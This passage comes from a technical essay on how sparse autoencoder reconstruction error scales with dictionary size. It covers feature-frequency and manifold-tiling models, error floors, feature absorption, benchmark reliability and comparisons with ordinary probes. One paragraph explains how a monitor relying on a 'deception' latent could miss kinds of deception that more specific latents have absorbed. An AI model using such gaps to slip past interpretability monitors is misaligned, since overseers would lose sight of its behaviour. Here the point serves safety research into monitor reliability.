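| Larger subject model | Higher | Flatter, by an unpublished amount |
| TopK instead of ReLU | Lower | Steeper |
| Too little training for large dictionaries | Higher at large sizes | Flatter |
| Different treatment of extremely large activations | Up to about twice as high | Almost the same |
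| Later tokens in a passage | Higher | Not measured |
| Another layer | Higher or lower | Different, unless the layers have different floors |

The row on extremely large activations comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports two versions of each autoencoder's error. At layers 7 and 13 of Gemma 3 1B, one version is about twice the other, but their slopes differ by less than 0.01.

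The last row of the table depends on which formula is fitted. Without an error floor, the slopes at the three layers of Gemma 2 2B range from 0.12 to 0.23, but when the formula includes a floor, the slopes are nearly equal and the floors differ. At the layer with the flattest slope, the fit without a floor predicts that a thousandfold increase from 65,000 latents would cut the error by 56 percent. The fit with a floor implies that no dictionary, however large, could cut it by much more than a quarter, because the floor makes up about three-quarters of the error at 65,000 latents.

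## Is there a mechanism that would justify extrapolation?

Statisticians ask for a mechanism behind a power law partly because knowing it makes extrapolation safer. If researchers know why error falls as dictionaries grow, they can check whether the cause will still operate at larger sizes. They may also be able to calculate the exponent from other measurements instead of fitting it to the curve they want to extend.

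For example, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to predict how quickly a language model's loss falls with the amount of training text. First, the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance m between them, roughly as m^(−β). Second, the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous m tokens, falls towards its limit roughly as m^(−γ). With P tokens of training text, the noise in any measured correlation is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance for m in the formula for uncertainty gives a loss that approaches its limit as P^(−γ/(2β)).

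The predicted exponents closely matched those of small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia, with no constant fitted to the curves of loss against data. The theory also implies that more training text should stop helping in this way once the detectable distance reaches the longest passage the model can read.

Sparse autoencoder scaling has no explanation this precise. Curvature and intrinsic dimension predict how the exponent varies between layers, but only through a regression fitted to other exponents. The other candidate explanations are based on which features a dictionary covers as it grows.

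### Learning features in order of frequency

In the simplest model, every feature is a single direction, either present at strength 1 or absent, and all the directions are perpendicular. If the dictionary has no latent for feature i, the reconstruction gains a squared error of 1 whenever that feature appears. Omitting the feature therefore adds its probability, pᵢ, to the average squared error, so the best use of n latents is to cover the n most common features.

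Number the features from most to least common, and suppose that pᵢ = c i^(−(1+a)). The remaining error is the total probability of the features without latents:

error(n) = c Σ_{i>n} i^(−(1+a)) ≈ c ∫ₙ^∞ x^(−(1+a)) dx = (c/a) n^(−a)

So a power-law distribution of feature frequencies produces a power-law relation between error and dictionary size. With a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 1.645. One latent removes the first term, 1, and leaves 0.645, or 39 percent of the original error.

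| Latents | Remaining error | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | |
| 2 | 24.0% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 7.1% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 3.7% | 0.52 |

The ratio approaches one half, as expected for an error proportional to 1/n. The error in this model has no floor, and it follows a power law as long as the feature frequencies do. Extending the curve therefore assumes that the frequencies of features nobody has found yet continue the same power law.

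### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether dictionaries cover concepts in order of frequency. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that each named a concept and recorded the five most active latents on the final token. Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

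Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, while rare ones mostly didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having one if its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so a concept had an even chance there if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of working latents, the three curves roughly coincided. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents.

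Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary.

This is good evidence that frequency governs which concepts get latents, at least for concepts with one-word names, but weaker evidence about error. A dictionary with no latent for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so a missing latent may add much less error than the simple model assumes.

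The threshold also fits poorly with a power law. In the simple model, a threshold of 1/n means that the nth feature's frequency is proportional to 1/n. This is Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow, and Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection to it in a footnote. But Zipf's law corresponds to a = 0. The derivation above fails there because the sum of 1/i grows without limit, so the number of features has to be finite. With M features, the remaining share of the error follows a logarithmic curve, about ln(M/n) / (ln M + 0.58). Each tenfold increase in n removes the same *amount* of error until none is left.

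The table compares this curve, for a billion features, with OpenAI's published formula at k = 32.

| Dictionary size | OpenAI's formula | Zipf's law, a billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.631 | 0.615 |
| 16,384 | 0.507 | 0.517 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.192 |
| 1 billion | 0.250 | 0 |

The pure Zipf curve and the published curve stay within 3 percent of each other up to 131,072 latents. The Zipf curve is probably wrong, because the two bend in opposite directions on logarithmic axes and adding a floor improved OpenAI's fits. Still, a real mechanism with some direct support can produce a curve this close to the published one and give a completely different prediction for a billion latents.

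Feature frequency also affects how much training data an autoencoder needs. Templeton and colleagues expect that if an autoencoder has to see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the tokens required will grow in proportion to the number of features. OpenAI's token counts grew only as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size, but the frequency model suggests they will eventually have to grow at least in proportion to n.

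Only some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent new concepts. A San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment that moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction. Some of the moved latents added new information, and others only divided an old latent more finely.

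### Tiling a manifold

A sparse autoencoder can keep dividing a feature among more latents when the feature isn't a single direction. Language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a simple manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle. The training loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. They call this tiling. If the manifold appears often enough, adding a latent to tile it more finely can lower the loss more than adding one for a rare feature.

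They worked out when this happens by adapting a model of how a neural network might divide its capacity between tasks, from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024). Suppose feature i gets nᵢ latents and leaves a loss of nᵢ^(−b) whenever it appears. A few latents are enough when b is large, but the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added when b is small. The best dictionary minimizes Σ pᵢ nᵢ^(−b), where the nᵢ add up to n.

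At the best allocation, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes, or moving a latent would lower the loss. An extra latent on feature i lowers the loss by about b pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+b)). Setting this equal for all features, with pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+a)), gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−g), where g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

If this gives a feature less than one latent, the feature gets none. The outcome in a large dictionary depends on whether g is above or below 1.

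- If b is greater than a, then g is below 1, and the sum of i^(−g) keeps growing as more features join. The latents spread out, the number of features found grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−a). This is the simple frequency model again, apart from a constant.
- If b is less than a, then g is above 1, and the sum converges. The most common features keep a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary gets. The last feature found, number D, gets about one latent, so n D^(−g) ≈ 1 and D grows as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). The loss falls as n^(−b).

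With a = 0.5 and b = 0.16, g is 1.29. The most common feature then takes up about a quarter of all latents, and a dictionary ten times larger finds only about six times as many features.

This can happen even when only one feature is a manifold. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others was a single direction, with frequencies proportional to i^(−1.5). When b was far below a, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

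A value of b = 0.05 reproduces that result. If the frequency of the most common feature is set to 1, the 97-millionth tile lowers the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), and covering feature number 3 million lowers it by (3 million)^(−1.5). Both reductions are about 2 in 10 billion.

### Do real dictionaries tile?

The answer depends on a and b, and nobody knows either value for a real language model. To estimate b, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial spheres. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.05 as the number of latents grew from 100 to 10,000, which is slow enough to cause trouble.

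When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss instead levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This case is probably more realistic, since features vary in intensity as well as in kind, and the researchers consider it the strongest argument against the worry.

They also looked for signs of tiling in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. If latents tile a manifold, neighbouring ones should point in nearly the same direction. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97 (where 1 means the same direction), but in the one they examined, all those neighbours were dead. An autoencoder trained on an image model had many more close pairs, though these may have been duplicates.

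Their estimates of a are less reliable. They ranked latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency, which fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. The paper interprets these as values of a between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. By its own definition, however, the slope is −(1 + a), which would make a negative, and tiling would then not be a threat at any positive b. But the ranking covers only the 100th to the 10,000th most common latents, and the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

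The researchers also suggest using the exponents for language-model size as a rough guide. Earlier studies put these at 0.07 and 0.34. If b is 0.05, the number of features found would grow as n^0.98 with the first exponent, which is harmless, and as n^0.78 with the second. The researchers conclude that they can't tell which regime real autoencoders are in.

Newer evidence from a real model is less reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoder designs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B and examined how they represented concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. A compact solution would use about as many latents for each concept as its manifold has dimensions. The autoencoders used well over that number, with overlapping latents that each responded to part of the range.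 For years, some latents responded to the final digit, firing once every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

This shows that real dictionaries use extra latents on manifolds, whereas the spheres of varying radius suggested that they would use only enough to form a basis. But Bhalla and colleagues used only two dictionary sizes, about 33,000 and 66,000 latents, and didn't measure how the share of latents used on manifolds changes with size. If that share stays small, the number of features found can still grow in proportion to the dictionary.

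We can't tell the regimes apart from Anthropic's frequency threshold. At the best allocation, covering one more rare feature reduces error as much as adding one more tile, so the threshold frequency is proportional to the steepness of the error curve in both regimes. It falls as n^(−(1+a)) without tiling and as n^(−(1+b)) with it. If the exponent that applies, a or b, is close to zero, the threshold falls roughly as 1/n.

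### What the floor might be

None of these models has a floor. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as a possible source of one. Such noise would be hard to remove because it has no common directions to learn, so extra latents help only when one happens to point slightly closer to the vector being reconstructed. For a random vector with 768 entries and 131,072 latents pointing in random directions, the best-matching latent accounts for only about 2.5 percent of the vector's squared length, and doubling the dictionary adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

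OpenAI's test used artificial noise, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain such noise. Shi and colleagues therefore describe a dense component, meaning one that no small set of directions captures, as a proposed explanation. They say nobody has yet identified such a component in a trained model.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found the linear map from x that best predicts the error vector, x − x̂. If a dictionary merely lacks latents for some features, and those features are nearly perpendicular to the rest, a linear map can pick them out of x. Mistakes in the latents' values or directions depend on x in a more complicated way and should mostly end up in the part that the map can't predict, which the researchers call nonlinear error.

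The linear map typically explained about half of the error vector, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length explained. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

At a middle layer in each of the two Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at fixed sparsity. If that continues, nonlinear error makes up only part of the floor, because the fitted power law for total error levels off somewhat higher than the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues attribute the gap to a dense component that a linear map can predict but a sparse dictionary can't learn. This split is uncertain because it relies on an extrapolated floor. At four other layers, the nonlinear error did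 fall somewhat with dictionary size, although those layers had few dictionaries to compare.

Further experiments suggest that the nonlinear part isn't mainly made up of features that don't have latents yet. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A slower and more accurate way of choosing the latents' values cut total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

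Dictionaries trained on earlier components of the model could predict between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear part, so it also isn't pure noise. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A planner therefore can't assume that the floor consists of activity that has no effect on the model's output.

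The method worked on artificial activations built from real latents, where the estimated components closely tracked the noise the team had added, but it failed on activations built from random directions, even with no noise added. So the split into linear and nonlinear error is only as reliable as the assumption that undiscovered features resemble the latents people already have.

Some of the linear error probably comes from features that are too rare for a general dictionary to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The frequency model predicts this, since medical features are more common in clinical text and therefore rank higher.

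### One error curve, two rates of discovery

The two regimes can produce the same error curve even though the number of features found grows very differently. If one model has a = 0.16 and features that each need a single latent, and another has a = 0.5 and manifolds with b = 0.16, the error in both falls as n^(−0.16). This is close to OpenAI's exponent for the reducible error at k = 32.

| Growth in dictionary size | Remaining error, both models | Growth in features found, no tiling | Growth in features found, with tiling |
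|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 69% | 10 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 33% | 1,000 times | 210 times |
| 1 million times | 11% | 1 million times | 44,000 times |

Even a perfectly precise measurement of reconstruction error could not distinguish these models. Forecasting whether a dictionary will cover a particular concept is easier, because the frequency threshold falls at the same rate in both models. Forecasting what share of the network's features it will cover also requires knowing how many features there are at each frequency.

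All of this assumes that training finds the best allocation, and on artificial data it often doesn't. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common, as expected from the frequency model.

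When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that limits active latents across a batch of activations instead of for each one, explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found an even wider gap using artificial features that tend to appear together. Across 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered the full set of features. Most latents pointed well away from the true feature directions, and about ten times as many latents were active as there were features present.

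## Does lower reconstruction error mean better understanding?

Reconstruction error can reach zero without anyone learning anything about the subject model. Gao and colleagues note that with an infinitely large dictionary and k = 1, the reconstruction is perfect but has no structure. Each latent only labels the activations that point in one direction.

Real dictionaries are far too small to reach this extreme if activations point in all directions. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, reducing the error to 0.10 with one latent per activation would then take more than 10^380 latents. If the activations filled only 20 dimensions, it would take tens of billions. Zaher and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 in Gemma 2, so a very large dictionary could perhaps get some of its accuracy by listing activations instead of finding structure in them.

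### OpenAI's other measures

Gao and colleagues therefore also ran tests that depend more directly on the latents, mostly on GPT-2 small. For one test, they collected 61 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a person is alive, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Larger dictionaries generally contained better predictors. Raising k improved the results at first and then made them worse. The team described the measure as quite noisy, and it relies on people being able to guess which features a model ought to have.

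They also tested whether short patterns of text could explain when a latent is active. A program took up to 16 examples of a latent's activity, cut each passage down to the shortest ending that still activated the latent, and replaced irrelevant tokens with wildcards. A good set of patterns has high precision (the latent is active where the patterns predict) and high recall (the patterns predict most of its activity). One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On average, latents were easier to explain in larger dictionaries and at smaller k.

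Precision matters more as dictionaries grow, because the latents become more specific. In OpenAI's example, a latent responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "any use of the word stop" is too broad, but an earlier automated method gives it a high score because that method depends mostly on recall.

In a third test, the team switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over GPT-2's predictions for the next 16 tokens. The effect covered the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible predictions, compared with 60 percent when they switched off a single entry of the activation vector. Effects were generally more concentrated with larger dictionaries and with larger values of k, though the trend for k reversed at k = 512.

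With k fixed, larger dictionaries had lower error and generally did better on all three tests, so error was a reasonable proxy in these experiments. It is a worse proxy when k changes, because raising k lowers the error but makes latents harder to explain with short patterns. Despite the good average scores, Gao and colleagues judged that a large fraction of the latents' activity, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

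### Two scores for one dictionary

Gao and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced by their 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions. The dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance by the usual score, but with this replacement GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

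where each L is the language model's prediction loss, and L_zero is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros do enormous damage, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 12 with zeros and 2 with the original activations. Recovering 98.2 percent then gives a loss of 2.18. The extra 0.18 is tiny next to 10, but a developer might have to spend ten times as much compute to lower a language model's loss by that amount.

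Even a small dictionary can score high. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report that a dictionary for GPT-2 small with only 768 latents, as many as the activation vector has entries, scores 91.5 percent. A dictionary 128 times larger scores 98.0 percent. If the baseline is the average activation instead of zeros, the scores are 87.6 and 97.0 percent.

The comparison with training compute is easier to interpret, but it averages over all kinds of text. GPT-4 with rebuilt activations might be slightly worse at everything or much worse at a few difficult things, and the difference would matter to a safety planner.

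### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is when a larger dictionary has several specific latents in place of a general one, as with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives another example from a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents, where one latent responds to tokens starting with lowercase l and another to tokens starting with capital L. This does little harm, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

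Feature absorption is a more serious problem. In another 16,000-latent dictionary, the researchers found a latent that seemed to respond to tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", which Gemma could spell. A latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main S latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so the component contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed it, turning off the "short" latent no longer significantly affected Gemma's ability to name the first letter.

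The researchers reproduced the problem with four artificial features at right angles. When the features appeared independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then allowed feature 1 to appear only together with feature 0, just as a feature for the word "short" would appear only together with a feature for "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 came to represent both features.

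Training favours absorption because it rebuilds the same activation with fewer active latents and less total activity. When two features are present, each with a strength of 1, two separate latents rebuild the activation exactly with a total activity of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the features also rebuilds it exactly, but with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty on activity is lower. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. When it does, absorption lowers the reconstruction error.

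Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Among the Gemma Scope autoencoders, it was more common in those with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common in sparser ones. They think their counts are too low because they included only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

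A monitoring system might rely on a latent that appears to respond to deception. If more specific latents have absorbed some kinds of deception, the monitor will miss those kinds. A larger dictionary has more latents that could absorb them in this way. Testing the latent on typical examples of deception may not reveal the gaps.

### Scores on SAEBench

*SAEBench* makes the widest comparison of dictionary sizes, covering more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, an automated score for how well people could understand the latents generally improved, as did the language models' performance when run on rebuilt activations. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder.

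For the automated score, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random passages, so a judge that always answers "none" is right about 71 percent of the time. Random passages also rarely include near misses, so an overly broad description such as "any use of the word stop" would probably pass because few of them contain the word. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from latents becoming rarer and easier to tell apart from random text.

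SAEBench also measures how well a few latents isolate a concept, with a test called spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender always go together. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. In most designs, larger dictionaries did worse at this. The trend persisted when researchers switched off more than 20 latents, so the cause wasn't simply that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

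This result is doubtful, however. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the same test on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he switched off 10 latents, better autoencoders tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.65), but the correlation was −0.31 with 50 latents and −0.64 with 500. SAEBench mainly reports results for 20 latents switched off.

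Some of the apparent harm from larger dictionaries may come from stopping training too early. SAEBench trained every autoencoder on 500 million tokens. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size, as OpenAI found for GPT-4, the largest dictionaries needed about six times as many tokens as the smallest.

Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption score, but it found problems with most of the other scores. In tests on four similar versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, only seven of 34 measures differed between versions by more than training noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error separated the autoencoders most clearly, which is a reason to expect smoother scaling curves for error than for any measure closer to understanding, even if both improve at the same rate.

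### Different dictionaries, different units

Bussmann and Leask compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, to measure how many of a larger dictionary's latents are new. They called a latent in a larger dictionary "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was 0.7 or less. About 35 percent were novel. The rest closely resembled latents in the smaller dictionary or were more specific versions of them.

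To check that the labels meant something, they took the dictionary with 1,536 latents and added its latents one at a time to the dictionary with 768:

| Type of latent | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 281 | 598 |

Adding similar latents often increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented most of what they contributed, so it was counted twice. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the squared error by almost 10 percent. One of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

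Bussmann and Leask then stitched novel latents from several sizes into one dictionary and retrained the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, the stitched dictionary had lower reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. This comparison is hard to interpret because the stitched dictionary had many more latents active on each token. The version with 10,485 latents, for example, had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 in an ordinary dictionary of similar size. They acknowledge that their threshold of 0.7 was somewhat arbitrary.

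A latent in a large dictionary isn't necessarily a basic unit either. Chanin and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Bussmann and others trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So a larger dictionary can divide a general latent too finely while leaving others as blends of several properties.

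Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Chanin, Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30 percent of latents recur when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points. Two teams could measure nearly the same reconstruction error but list quite different features for the same model.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

A more practical test is whether autoencoders help people do something better than they could without them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probing, which means training a small classifier to read some fact from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1 8B. Their baselines were five standard kinds of classifier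 that take the original activations as input. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already had the baselines would gain anything from autoencoders. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first without and then with the autoencoder probes available. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. (An extra option can hurt if it does well on the validation data by luck.)

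Plentiful data favours ordinary classifiers, so the team also tried harder conditions in which interpretable latents might have an advantage:

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- classes in which between 5 and 95 percent of the examples were positive
- training data with up to half of the labels flipped at random
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

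The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of the first three conditions, and in the last they often did worse than plain logistic regression. One probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe's performance in another language.

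In a preliminary comparison of dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million latents, size was relatively unimportant for the probes' success, though increasing the number of active latents did help. A planner who forecast the probes' success by extending an error curve would have expected larger dictionaries to bring an improvement that didn't happen.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got a negative result on a safety-relevant task in 2025, which Chanin likens to the probing results. The team said in its report's title that it was "deprioritising" research on sparse autoencoders, but the company still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that year.

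Autoencoders have also done poorly in some tests of steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to change its output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a benchmark for making Llama-3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Directly adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with autoencoder latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole gap to the autoencoder, because the two methods used different layers.

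### Untrained models and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights to test whether latents could look meaningful even when the subject model had learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. It may reflect patterns in the text, since even a random network responds differently to different words.

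Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder random instead. Chanin reports that these random baselines matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, on probing and on editing the subject model's behaviour. This is a problem for the measures as well as for autoencoders, because if random directions can get the same score, an improvement in that score may have little to do with finding the subject model's features.

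Even a latent that matches a real feature may play no part in the model's computation. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* describes autoencoders trained on small models of artificial languages with known grammars. Their reconstruction loss followed a scaling law in dictionary size. Some latents tracked features of the input, but this didn't mean the model was using them. So reconstruction loss can follow a clean scaling law, and latents can be recognizable, even when the latents don't explain the model's behaviour.

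Changing a latent and watching the output is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others, in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. The edit therefore didn't show how the model had produced its original answer.

### Changes with dictionary size

| Measure | Change as dictionaries grow | Main reservation |
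|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Improves | A mere list of activations could also achieve a low error |
| Performance with rebuilt activations | Improves | The usual score hides large losses |
| Automated explanation score | Improves | Untrained models can score about as well |
| Explanation by short patterns | Improves | Tested on GPT-2 small, with very simple patterns |
| Concentration of a latent's effects | Improves | Tested on GPT-2 small |
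| Best latents for a known concept | Improve in GPT-2 small, change little in SAEBench | Noisy |
| Probes that use many latents | Change little | Cover only concepts that people have labelled |
| Absorption | Worsens | Tested only on the first letters of words |
| Isolation of a concept in a few latents | Worsens in most designs | The test sometimes ranks better dictionaries lower |

The measures that improve mostly concern how well the dictionary as a whole rebuilds activations, or how easy it is to describe a typical latent. The measures that stall or worsen concern whether a particular concept has its own complete and reliable latent. Finding a model's plans, or its knowledge that it is being tested, would depend mainly on having such latents.

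### The case for sparse autoencoders

Some of these failures may be specific to certain autoencoder designs. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation without the other latents. This favors keeping general latents even as more specific ones appear. In SAEBench, at the usual sparsities, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of eight measures, including absorption and probing, in Gemma 2 2B. They were also the only design that generally got better at isolating concepts as dictionaries grew, although that result relies on the test that Chanin found unreliable.

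Yet their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK autoencoders. A laboratory choosing between the two designs by reconstruction error would have rejected the one with better latents. It could still use an error curve to compare sizes within one design, where error and latent quality are more likely to improve together.

Researchers have also found practical uses for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) when labelled data was scarce. Lamsiyah and colleagues list more recent successes, including systems from 2026 that detect when a model's answer goes beyond the documents it was given. Another system improves searches across several languages by removing the part of each text's representation that identifies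 its language.

Some of these gains depend heavily on the setup. Editing sentiment-related latents in Gemma 2 2B raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another. A method for correcting answers that irrelevant documents had disrupted required the right answer in advance. Some favourable classification results came from comparisons with weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues improved how ordinary probes combined information from all the tokens in a passage, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank.

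All the comparisons with probes also start from a concept that someone has already named and labelled. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues (2025) recommend using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and advise against using them to act on known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and consider autoencoders more compelling when researchers can reuse one set of latents to explore many questions.

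Dictionary size probably matters more for discovery than for probing. The novel latents in Bussmann and Leask's larger dictionaries are direct evidence that size adds information, and in Claude 3 Sonnet, rarer concepts got their own latents only as dictionaries grew. A researcher who finds an unexpected latent can collect examples of the concept and train an ordinary probe to detect it. The probe need not miss the same cases as the latent, provided that the examples include some on which the latent did not activate.

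## Have forecasts from scaling laws held up on larger models?

A curve with several adjustable constants can pass close to every point used to fit it and still miss the next one. A stricter test is to fit the curve without the largest runs and check how well it predicts them. The test is stricter still if researchers record their prediction before they know the result, because then they can't choose the formula that happened to work. Researchers have run such tests several times for language models but rarely for interpretability tools.

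### Prediction loss

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known success. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained in the same way, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, according to a survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The technical report describes the accuracy as high and plots it, but gives no figure for the error.

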